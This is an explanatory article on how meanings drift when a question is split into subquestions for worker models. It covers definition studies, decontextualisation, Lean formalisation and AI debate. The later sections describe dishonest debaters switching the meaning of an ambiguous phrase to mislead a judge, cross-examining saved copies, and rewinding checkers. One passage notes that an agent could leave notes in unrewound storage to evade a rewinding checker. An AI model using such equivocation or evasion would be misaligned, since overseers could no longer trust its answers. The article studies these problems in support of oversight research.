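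A model also labelled the 157 errors that GPT-5.6-terra still made when given the definition. It attributed 53 to GPT-5.6-terra using the default reading anyway, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other information and 15 to inadequate definitions. Wu and Xiao considered this analysis inconclusive, but it suggests that the errors have several causes.

The questions were also harder than a typical sample. Wu and Xiao used a small model to rank 6,529 contract questions by difficulty, then took 300 from each of five bands. The hardest band contained only 505 questions, so it was overrepresented. Without definitions, GPT-5.6-terra got 21.3 per cent of the selected questions wrong. Adjusted for the selection, the estimated error rate for the full collection is 13.2 per cent.

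On a separate set of 671 contract questions, accuracy rose from 77.2 to 98.2 per cent with the contract's original wording. Wu and Xiao call these questions "definition-anchored", so the definition probably contained more of what a reader needed. A parent's definition therefore works well when it settles the case, and much less well when the case depends on something the definition only mentions.

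Many ordinary questions don't depend on the exact limits of a definition. Adding definitions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in an existing test of whether statements follow from a contract, and by even less in another that asks models to find clauses. Wu and Xiao wrote their own questions to test the exact limits of definitions, so the error rates of 21 and 30 per cent without definitions aren't estimates of how often terms drift.

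### Errors that repeat

If a parent could tell which workers lacked a definition, it would need to help only those workers. An obvious way to look for them is to ask the same question again, since a confused worker might give different answers.

Wu and Xiao tried this on the 761 questions about invented vocabularies. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered with randomness turned off and got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with randomness turned on. For 93 of the 229 errors (41 per cent), which Wu and Xiao call "stable", all ten answers repeated the same mistake. Taking the most common of the ten answers left 142 of the errors (62 per cent) uncorrected. For ordinary words with new meanings, it left 65 per cent uncorrected.

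Even this may overstate how much repetition helps. Of the 87 errors that voting corrected, 61 were on questions that DeepSeek first got wrong and then answered correctly all ten times. The first answers were generated with randomness turned off, which normally produces a model's most likely answer, so ten random answers should very rarely agree on a different one. Something else may have changed between the two runs.

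The model's stated confidence was no better as a warning. Across 456 of the questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right answer about 62 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The figure fell to 46 per cent for ordinary words with new meanings, which is no better than chance. It reached 72 per cent for made-up words, perhaps because an unfamiliar word is a sign that something is missing.

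Confidence became more useful once a model had the definition. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its confidence in each answer. On the contract questions, its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64 per cent of the time without a definition and 87 per cent of the time with a drafted gloss. The gloss also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that Jev became better at assessing its own answers. Still, a parent would do better to supply the definition first and then check the answers in which the worker reports low confidence.

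Using a different model as a second worker doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-6-astra got 83 of the 456 questions wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78 per cent of those wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been 29 per cent. DeepSeek could have supplied the right answer in only about 18 of the 83 cases. Mistakes in the answer key could cause some of this overlap, but probably not much, since GPT-6-astra got only 1.8 per cent of the questions wrong when given a drafted gloss.

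This is strong evidence against relying on agreement between workers, at least when none of them has the definition. It is weaker evidence about whether models can notice that they need the definition, because Wu and Xiao made the models choose an answer and didn't let them ask for clarification, decline to answer or search the source. A worker with those options might do better, though survey respondents who could have asked for definitions seldom did.

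### Does rewording a definition alter it?

A parent will often have reason to shorten a definition before passing it on. Wu and Xiao compared the source's wording with glosses a model drafted from it. In the table, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the questions about invented vocabularies, and V4.1 Flash answered those about Reddit and the cryptocurrency exchange.

| Questions | No definition | Source's wording | Drafted gloss |
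|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| Contracts, separate set (671) | 77.2% | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| Cryptocurrency exchange (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% |

The source's wording did better than the drafted gloss in all four sets, but the comparison is fair only for the invented vocabularies in the first row. There, the question writer had seen only examples of usage, and the gloss did almost as well. In the other three sets, the question writer had seen the source's definition, so the questions may echo its words. The Reddit and exchange questions also have the least reliable answer keys. Both checking models supported only three of the 20 keys they examined for Reddit and five of the 20 for the exchange.

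The new errors are still a reason for caution. On Reddit questions, the community's own entry turned nine correct answers into wrong ones, while the drafted gloss turned 58. A reworded definition can apparently mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested how much a model's labels for texts depend on the definition it is given of a concept such as terrorism. Switching between competing definitions changed between 2.9 and 61.0 per cent of labels, depending on the concept and model. In every case, rewording a single definition changed fewer labels, which suggests that the models were using the content of the definitions. A parent could check a shortened definition in the same way, by giving a few subquestions to fresh workers with the original definition and with the shortened one.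 If many answers change, the shortened version should be reviewed.

Similarity between two texts is a poor test of whether they mean the same thing. *When Less is More* (2026) studied models that compress a passage into a small set of numbers, from which another model reconstructs the text. At the mildest level of compression, the largest Llama model reproduced the original wording more closely than a much smaller one, scoring 0.97 against 0.90. But with the larger model, only 64 per cent of answers to questions about details such as who did what were correct, compared with 82 per cent with the smaller one. In one of the paper's examples, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny."

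Those models weren't asked to paraphrase a definition, so the figures don't apply to that task. But the dwarves example does show which words to check in a paraphrase. Short words such as "except", "only" and "unless" often determine what a definition includes.

Rewording can also make a definition sound less firm. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models new meanings for words in sentences they had to translate. When the sentence favoured the word's usual meaning, the models still used the new one 64 per cent of the time, but this fell to about 39 per cent when the researchers stated the new meaning tentatively. A council that wants workers to count everyone under eighteen should therefore write that "child" means anyone under eighteen, not that it may include them.

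The text that follows a definition can change how a model applies it, even when the definition is firm. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told models how to interpret a word and then showed them a sentence containing it. Across 870 pairs of words, the way the sentence used the word could preserve, weaken or reverse the instruction's effect. A subquestion about "children in nurseries and primary schools" could similarly lead a worker back to thinking of younger children, whatever the attached definition says.

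### What happens over ten subquestions

A small error rate on each subquestion can become a large one for the parent question. If a worker answers each subquestion correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it answers all n correctly with probability pⁿ. The table calculates this for ten subquestions, using Wu and Xiao's results.

| Model and questions | Each answer right | All ten right |
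|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, invented vocabularies, no definition | 69.9% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same questions, source's definition | 96.6% | 71% |
| GPT-6-astra, invented vocabularies, no definition | 81.8% | 13% |
| GPT-6-astra, same questions, drafted gloss | 98.2% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, contracts, no definition | 78.7% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, same questions, contract's definition | 84.0% | 17% |

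To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten subquestions right, a worker would need to answer each one correctly about 99 per cent of the time. None of these models reached that accuracy, even with a definition.

The calculation assumes that every subquestion depends on a term with a special meaning and is as hard as Wu and Xiao's questions. Most trees will be easier. At the adjusted error rate of 13.2 per cent for contracts, GPT-5.6-terra would answer all ten subquestions correctly about 24 per cent of the time without definitions. That is better than the 17 per cent it gets with definitions on the harder selection, so the contract rows shouldn't be read as a forecast for contract work in general.

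It also assumes that a wrong answer to any one subquestion makes the final answer wrong. But errors can cancel, as they sometimes did when counting primes, and some subquestions barely affect the result.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent, since subquestions that share a term tend to go wrong together. The table therefore underestimates the chance of a perfect set of answers. In the extreme case, where the worker gets either all ten subquestions right or all ten wrong, DeepSeek's chance of a perfect set without a definition would be 70 per cent instead of 3 per cent. But failures would be harder to detect, because the ten wrong answers would be consistent with one another.

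### What a glossary for models needs

Parents can avoid rewriting definitions for every subquestion by keeping a glossary and attaching the relevant entries. Each entry should keep the source's wording and record where it came from, so that a checker can compare the entry with the source. If an entry is too long to attach in full, the parent can add a short explanation but should test it first.

All workers need the same version of a definition. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial system in which nothing ensured that AI agents shared one version of the definitions, so one agent could work from an older description of the factory than another. Agents could also call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". The paper doesn't report how often this caused wrong answers, but both problems are easy to prevent with a version number and one agreed name for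 each thing.

A glossary entry should also state its scope, meaning which questions it applies to. In some of Wu and Xiao's tests, models applied special meanings from a glossary to questions that used the words in their usual sense, and stating the scope reduced some of these effects. The council's entry for "child" should say that it applies to questions about who the sports programme reaches. Otherwise, a worker asked how many coaches have children might leave out grown-up sons and daughters.

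A definition that refers to other definitions has to be passed on with them. An entry for "Trademarks" that refers to Exhibit A is of little use without the exhibit, and an entry that defines a child as any resident under eighteen needs another for "resident". Someone also has to decide what to do when the entries don't settle a case. The labelling study on terrorism let models mark a text as indeterminate, and one model did so for between 17.1 and 71.2 per cent of texts, depending on the definition. A worker who must return a number has to invent a rule for a case the definition doesn't cover, but if the worker may report the gap, the parent can extend the definition.

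The parent must also choose which terms to send. Leaving workers to search the document for definitions is risky. When Wu and Xiao retrieved sets of passages from contracts, only 29 to 44 per cent of the sets included the relevant definition. Adding the definition of every listed term they detected raised accuracy on 1,200 questions from 82.1 to 88.2 per cent, and this simple rule worked as well as any. A more elaborate method, which sent only the definitions it rated most important, reached 87.1 per cent, even though it used the answer key.

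If there isn't room to define every term, it's sensible to start with the most frequent ones. In a small test with 63 contract questions, GPT-5.6-terra got 51 right with no definitions and 61 with all of them. With enough definitions for half of the questions, it got 59 right when the most frequent terms had priority, at least as many as with any of the more complicated methods. Frequent terms weren't much more likely to cause errors, but a definition that applies to many questions has more chances to help.

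Finding terms that nobody has listed is harder. Wu and Xiao asked a model what each term meant and measured how far its answer was from the source's definition. This distance separated redefined words from ordinary ones almost perfectly in the invented vocabularies. On Reddit, the distance was only weakly related to which definitions corrected errors, and for the cryptocurrency exchange there was no clear relationship. The method also needs a definition to compare against, so it can't help a council that has never written down what it means by "live in the district".

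## Can a subquestion be worded so that it stands alone?

A parent can often word a subquestion so that it stands alone, but only after noticing which of its words depend on context, and an ordinary word with a special meaning is easy to miss. Researchers call rewriting a sentence or question to make sense by itself decontextualisation. Most of their work concerns fact-checking, where a language model splits a text into separate claims and a checker looks up each one. A claim taken out of a text loses its context much as a subquestion does, though none of the fact-checking studies below split up a question.

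*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can interpret it without context, and so that it is true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its context. In the paper's example, "Their best result thus far" becomes the Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup.

The definition carries over to subquestions. If q is the original subquestion and q′ the rewritten one, then in the notation used earlier the rewrite works when

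A(q′, s) = A(q, r)

where s is the worker's default reading and r is the intended meaning. The worker can go on reading every word in the ordinary way, because the parent has picked words whose ordinary meaning is the right one. The equation has to hold whatever the facts turn out to be, since two different questions can have the same answer by luck.

### One subquestion, step by step

The council's subquestion was "How many children live in the district?" The first step is to list everything in it that depends on outside context, including "children", "live", "the district" and the present tense, which implies a date.

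The second step is to find what each of these terms means. The parent question defines a child as anyone under eighteen. The council's notes name the district, which we'll call Harwood, and the register of members gives the date, 1 March 2026. But nobody has written down what "live" means, so the council decides that a child lives where they have their main home.

Third, the council writes these meanings into the question: "How many people aged under eighteen had their main home in Harwood district on 1 March 2026?" The new wording avoids the word "children", whose ordinary meaning could have misled the worker.

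The last step is to reread the parent question and compare the new question with the old one to make sure nothing else has changed. A draft about "pupils under eighteen" would have left out toddlers. With the final wording, a worker who finds the right table answers 1,300 instead of 1,000.

Existing methods are weakest for this purpose at the first step. Choi and colleagues list the edits their annotators made, such as replacing pronouns, completing names, deleting connecting words like "for instance" and adding phrases implied by the context. None of these edits replaces an ordinary word with the special meaning its author gave it. The researchers judged whether a rewrite was sufficient by looking for expressions that could still refer to more than one thing, so they would probably have accepted "How many children live in Harwood district?"

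### How often rewriting succeeds

Choi and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the sentences they took from English Wikipedia could stand alone as they were, and annotators could fix most of the rest with small edits. The annotators judged that roughly 10 per cent of the sentences couldn't be fixed this way, often because the sentence belonged to a story or relied heavily on the few sentences before it. Wikipedia is a favourable case, since its writers assume little about the reader. In a pilot, news and literary text were much harder, and so were technical articles within Wikipedia.

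Two of the researchers then examined 100 sentences that both people and a language model had rewritten. They judged 78.5 per cent of the human rewrites and 67.5 per cent of the model's to be sufficiently and correctly decontextualised. Both sets of rewrites sometimes left out when something happened or a phrase the sentence needed. The model was a version of T5, which is old, and current models should do better, but the human figure suggests the task isn't easy for people either. Some of the rejected rewrites might have satisfied a reader with different background knowledge.

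Their definition also assumes that the new reader shares the original reader's time, place and culture, which is why "thus far" stays in the sentence about Croatia. A parent can't assume this about a language model whose training data ended a year ago, so a subquestion about "the current mayor" needs a date.

### Splitting a text into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which checks each sentence for ambiguity before splitting it into claims. A language model looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for unclear grammar. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If readers who had seen the surrounding text would probably still disagree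 about the meaning, Claimify leaves the sentence out. A fact-checker can skip the sentence, but a parent who needs the answer has to go back to whoever asked the parent question.

Claimify often puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A parent could do the same, so that a reviewer can see which words were added.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on answers written by Microsoft Copilot. They first checked whether each claim followed from its source. Then they had a model rewrite the claim with all its context, and searched the web separately for evidence on the original claim and the full version. The ranges in the table come from two search engines.

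| Method | Claim followed from its source | Verdict changed with full context | Both versions supported, but the short one's evidence didn't fit the full one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 11.5–12.5% | 7.0–7.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 13.0–13.5% | 7.9–8.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 12.5–13.0% | 8.4–9.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 11.9–12.6% | 8.1–9.8% |

The last column covers cases that closely resemble equivocation. Suppose a text describes someone called Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and a method extracts the claim that Miller has been described as an architect. A search for this shortened claim might find John Miller, who designs buildings, while a search for the full claim finds Stephen Miller, the political adviser. Both claims come out as true, so a reader who saw only the verdicts wouldn't notice that "architect" had changed meaning.

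A claim can therefore follow from its source and still mislead whoever checks it. The exact rates are less reliable than this finding. GPT-4o both split and judged the claims, and when the researchers labelled 80 claims, they disagreed with it on five, so a difference between 99.0 and 99.2 per cent is not meaningful. Some verdicts probably changed because of what each search happened to find. A longer claim is also harder to support, even when the short one was clear enough.

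A more recent study found fewer changes of meaning, though it counted them differently. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, split answers to veterinary questions into claims and analysed the errors in 120 passages. They labelled five passages, or about 4 per cent, as "semantic drift", their term for any change of meaning during splitting.

In one of these, the source linked the combination of old age and a brain lesion to a higher risk of early death, but the extracted claims linked each factor to that risk separately. Another source said there was limited evidence for treating abdominal pain in horses with low-dose ketamine, and the model extracted the claim that vets use ketamine for this. No single word changed its meaning in either case, so a glossary wouldn't have helped. The model also kept phrases such as "the same cohort" in a couple of other passages, although it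 had seen the preceding text and could have replaced them.

Correcting all the splitting errors changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the average score across all 120 passages by 0.006. The effects are small partly because each score combines several claims. If a parent question depended on a single claim about the brain lesion, no other claims would dilute the effect of an error in it.

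### Enough context, but no more

Adding context can help a subquestion stand alone, but too much can cause problems. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should say just enough to identify the right person or event. A claim about "Ann Jansson" might match a namesake, and adding "the Swedish footballer" may prevent that. If the claim also includes her date of birth and club, a document about her won't support it unless the document mentions both.

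Gunjal and Durrett tested how often a rewrite adds an unnecessary fact. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". A document that gives the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation supports only the original claim. Unnecessary facts caused this failure in 1.7 per cent of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6 per cent with a simpler one. But a model wrote the test documents specifically to leave out the extra facts, so ordinary documents would probably cause fewer failures.

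They then took 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with somebody else, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. They counted a judgement as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the article about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Average length | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
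| Cautious prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Context helped, but even the best method correctly handled fewer than four in ten unsupported claims. When several people share a name, a claim that is false of one may well be true of another. The researchers chose people with shared names because these cases are hard, and they used a small checking model from 2023, so the errors and gains may not be typical.

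Gunjal and Durrett also examined 25 rewritten claims from each method by hand. The cautious prompt left 19 of them ambiguous, and the simple prompt added too much to 14. Their method, which first identifies a detail that distinguishes the namesakes, such as a profession or year of birth, avoided both problems in 13 of the 25.

An unneeded detail can do more damage in a subquestion than in a claim. A checker may reject a false detail in a claim, but a worker usually assumes the details in a question are true. For example, GPT-5 described the novel *The Night We Met* as a song, which sent its executor to the wrong work. A parent should add only details that the worker needs and that it has found in the parent question or its sources.

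### Does splitting make the final verdict more accurate?

Hu, Long and Wang note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) that some fact-checking studies report improvements from splitting claims and others report losses. When *MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting claims with GPT-4, accuracy hardly changed, but the time and cost rose by a factor of two to four.

The evidence supplied with each subquestion seems to matter a lot. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into parts improved accuracy only when each part came with evidence selected for that part. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, accuracy did not improve on some sets of claims and could fall. A worker with a clear subquestion therefore still needs the right evidence to answer it.

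*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth. A parent can follow every step above and still have no proof that the parts together are equivalent to the original question. Such proofs are possible in languages much stricter than English.

### Definitions that a computer checks

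In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a language with exact rules, and a core program called the kernel checks each proof. Proofs of large theorems usually use lemmas, smaller results that separate workers can prove. If two lemmas are about prime numbers, both refer to the same stored definition of "prime". If a worker has a different idea of what a prime is, the kernel rejects any proof that depends on that idea.

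A term therefore cannot drift between two lemmas that refer to the same definition. In the earlier example of counting primes, the parent would have had to write the ranges as 0 < n ≤ 5 and 5 < n ≤ 10, so neither worker could have counted 5 in the wrong range.

Shared definitions help only if workers use them. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for translating mathematical research into Lean, with an instruction that the translation must use the Lean library's name for an idea if there is one, even where the source also spells the idea out in a mathematically equivalent way.

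A formal definition can still surprise people. The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so Lean needs some value for 3 − 5. Lean's *Natural numbers* explains that subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. On the integers, which include negative numbers, the same expression gives −2, so what the minus sign does depends on the kind of number. One example on that page puts 3 − 5 into a function that expects an integer and subtracts 1 from it, and the result is −3.

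In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean's main mathematics library, mathlib, calls this 0 a "garbage value" in *data.nat.psub* and offers another form of subtraction that returns no value when the result would be negative. The ordinary form still confuses people. In *confusing behavior of 'tauto'*, Homza (2022) told other Lean users that one of Lean's automatic proof commands had proved a false statement. They replied that the statement was true because the subtraction in it stopped at 0.

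### When the translation changes the question

Suppose the council wants to know whether its income covered its spending in every month. A worker writes this in Lean as "income minus spending is at least 0" and uses natural numbers for both. In a month with an income of 3 and spending of 5, Lean computes the difference as 0, so the statement holds. It would hold for any figures, so the worker could prove that the council never ran a deficit. The proof contains no mistake and every lemma in it uses the same subtraction, but the meaning changed when the worker translated the question from English.

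AIProver's instructions guard against this by telling the model to decide at the start which kind of number a statement is about. They warn that a statement about the wrong kind can pass Lean's checks without being a faithful translation.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a subtler example. The English theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum. The faithful Lean version has to add that the set isn't empty, a condition mathematicians take for granted. Without it, the Lean version is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. A worker who tries to prove that version will fail and may discover the problem.

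A third version reverses the order of "there is a point x" and "for every point y". The theorem is that there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at every point y. With the order reversed, each y needs only some x where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because x can be y. This version is more dangerous because a worker can prove it immediately and others may then cite it as the real theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that current translation systems accept all three versions.

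### How often translations fail

*LeanSide* (2026) has the most useful count. It describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean and back into English. The table shows how many of the results experts judged unfaithful to what the students had written.

| Student's step | Steps examined | Unfaithful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |
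| All | 1,155 | 40 | 3.5% |

The translation changed few steps overall, but it was about eleven times as likely to change an incorrect step as a correct one. Mistakes can be found only if the translation preserves them, so *FaithformBench* (2026) applies its standard of faithfulness to invalid reasoning as well as valid reasoning.

In 12 of the cases, the system had corrected a small error even though it was instructed to keep the student's meaning. One student left out a transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean rejects such a statement, so the system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which fixed the student's mistake. Other translations turned a vague step into a stronger claim than the student had intended. In at least one case, the meaning changed only in the translation back into English.

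These figures come from one system and one group of students, so they don't establish a general error rate for translation into Lean. But they suggest that the error rate can be low on average and still be much higher among the wrong answers that a parent most needs to catch.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) assembled 227 statements from university textbooks to test translation into Lean. It flags 18 of them, about 8 per cent, as flawed before translation, because they were either false in the original book or had lost context during extraction. Those that had lost context could not stand alone, and no translator could be sure of restoring what they meant.

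Reviewers can catch many mistranslations by comparing specific features. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model check that the English and Lean versions concern the same objects and ranges of numbers, that each implication runs in the same direction, and that phrases such as "for every" and "there is" come in the same order. The last check would catch the reversed theorem about maximums.

Comparing the two statements isn't enough if the fault lies in a definition. Every lemma that uses the definition will be wrong in the same way, so the lemmas will still be consistent with one another. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instructs its checkers to read the definitions that a formal statement uses, and to mark phrases in the source whose meaning is never settled.

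### Which questions can be made formal

Mathematics suits this treatment best, because mathematicians have already agreed on definitions for most of their terms. Arithmetic on official records also suits it well. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with the figures companies have filed and passes the calculation to a program that checks it exactly. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

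Formal methods help much less with questions that depend on what a reader will infer. *SoK* points out that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead people. Choi and colleagues also deliberately exclude implied meaning from the definition they use. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that its best result was losing a final, the reply implies "no" without stating it. A judge deciding whether a film critic was glad about a film's politics constantly has to weigh such hints.

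Many questions are mixed. The council could write "under eighteen" as a rule about dates of birth and have a program divide one headcount by the other and compare the result with a half. It could even write "lives in the district" as a rule about registered addresses. But somebody has to decide which children the council wants to count before any of this can be translated.

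## Can questioning the workers expose a changed meaning?

Questioning a worker can expose a changed meaning if the possible readings of the term lead to different answers and the worker can't tell which answer would suit the argument. Most of the research on this concerns debates in which one side is trying to mislead. Unintentional drift is harder to expose this way, because a worker who has misread a term will usually explain it consistently.

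### Debates about physics

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people as a stand-in for debates between AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

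The early free-form debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore had each debater break their argument into short claims. The debate moved to one disputed claim, then to a disputed part of that claim, and so on, until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. This amounts to following one branch of a question tree instead of answering every subquestion.

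The new format exposed a problem with ambiguity. Debaters had about 250 characters to explain concepts that the judge had often never met, and when the debate moved to a single claim, it left out the text that showed what the claim's words meant. Dishonest debaters could then say they had meant whatever suited the part of the argument under attack. The judge couldn't rule against everyone who used ambiguous phrases, because honest debaters used them too.

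The trick has a simple form. A debater argues for a false conclusion, Y, with two claims:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two readings. X1 is true but doesn't imply Y, while X2 implies Y but is false. The debater says they meant X1 if the opponent challenges the first claim, and X2 if the opponent challenges the second. Each defence works by itself, and the debate never gets to the other claim because it follows only one branch.

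Unlike honest drift, this involves one person who knows both readings and chooses between them after hearing the challenge.

### The iceberg with an air bubble

One of the team's problems involves an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub full to the brim with water. The dishonest debater argues that if the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows.

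Suppose, for example, that the ice weighs 900 grams and the air weighs almost nothing. The floating iceberg then displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water. Say the bubble accounts for 200 of these and the ice for 700. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until the ice alone displaces 900.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
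|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only (X1) | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and air (X2) | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |

The water level stays the same, so the tub doesn't overflow. The opponent talks about the ice if the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, and about the whole iceberg if the honest debater denies that an increase would cause an overflow.

The honest debater could point out that the opponent had used the phrase differently earlier. This may sometimes have worked, but the team didn't find it reliable, because the explanation took up scarce space and was hard for a judge to follow. The phrase also had other readings. For example, "displacement" might include the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water. The team expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

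### Questioning a copy from before the challenge

Barnes and Christiano's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. With AI debaters, the iceberg debate might go like this:

1. The dishonest debater claims that the iceberg's displacement increases, and the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. The honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air.
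3. If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater challenges the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers "both", the honest debater challenges the claim that the displacement increases.
4. If the dishonest debater later switches to the other meaning, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's answer.

The copy can't choose the convenient meaning because it doesn't know which claim the honest debater will challenge. Answering at random doesn't help either. If five copies each choose between the two meanings at random, they will all agree only one time in 16, and the honest debater can show the judge any disagreement. In a sample debate about the number of primes up to 10, the dishonest debater had to define "between" with inequality signs, and the definition made one of their own counts false.

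A debater could also refuse to answer, perhaps by claiming that the question makes no sense. The honest debater would then rephrase it. If that failed, they would show the judge the refusal when the opponent tried to rely on the disputed claim. The team admitted that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

### What the theory adds

In the original mathematical model of debate, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with modest memory, even if it needs an enormous number of steps. Barnes and Christiano claimed that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and is probably much larger. A solution to a NEXP problem may be far too long for a person to read, but a computer with enough time could check it.

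Their example is a computation with 2ⁿ steps. If n is 20, that's about a million steps. The debaters disagree about the computer's final state, meaning everything in its memory at the end. The dishonest debater says what the state was halfway through, and the honest debater challenges whichever half contains a mistake. Repeating this 20 times leaves a single step for the judge to check.

This works if each state is short enough to write down. If a state has a million digits, the judge can read only a vague description of it, and the dishonest debater can have two halfway states in mind, one that follows correctly from the start and another that leads to the false ending.

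In the first round, the honest debater can avoid this problem by asking for a digit on which the two states differ. But after another round or two, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are also vague. Too many combinations may then fit the descriptions for any practical number of questions to show which half contains the mistake.

Cross-examination solves this by questioning copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start. The honest debater might ask for digit 5,012 of the state after 300,000 steps. The copies don't know which part of the computation is in dispute, so if their answers are consistent, they form a fixed record of the whole computation, even though nobody writes it out. The honest debater can look for the step where this record breaks the rules, and the judge needs only the few digits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater changes one of those digits,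 a copy's earlier answer contradicts the change.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a form of cross-examination in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask whether a proposition is true or false. The opponent's answer then counts in the main debate.

The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that each can predict the other's answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider it unclear whether debate will work for debaters with realistic limits. The proof also depends on the honest debater being able to ask about any part of a computer's state, which is possible because the state is a list of digits. Ordinary words don't allow this, since no complete list of questions would pin down what someone means by "child".

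In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have a checker return an AI model to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. They prove that this gives the checker the same power as questioning several models that can't communicate.

The guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the checker doesn't rewind. For example, an agent with a shared folder could leave a note recording which meaning it chose, and a restored copy could read it. Guan and colleagues' method also requires the final answer to stay the same if a small fraction of the underlying answers change. A term whose meaning has drifted may break this condition, since it can affect every answer that depends on it.

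### Did it work with people?

Barnes and Christiano thought cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no success rate and didn't count how many debates depended on an ambiguous phrase. Their trials are good evidence that people can exploit ambiguity when they want to win, but don't show how much of the problem cross-examination removes.

They also couldn't test it directly, because nobody can save a copy of a person. Barnes made this point in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan and said that being able to question past copies had made debate between AI systems seem much more promising to her. The team proposed two substitutes for people.

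The first was backtracking. If a debater's explanation of an earlier statement surprised the opponent, the two returned to the round containing that statement. The debater committed to a meaning, and they replayed the debate from there. Backtracking depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back to stop the debate from finishing.

The second version would use teams of two, with one member of each team leaving the room while the others debated. If a debater suspected an opponent of changing a definition to suit the argument, the opponent's partner would come back and define the term using the earlier part of the debate and their team's notes. The challenger's partner would then try to tell the two definitions apart, and a correct guess would win the debate. The researchers hadn't tested this version when they proposed it.

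Readers of the proposal soon found problems with the team version. A random guess between two definitions is right half the time, so a team that expected to lose could improve its chances by making a baseless challenge. A challenge also let a debater share more of the debate with their absent partner, who might pick up hints about which story to tell. And a partner who could predict how the debate would go might match the changed definition without having seen it.

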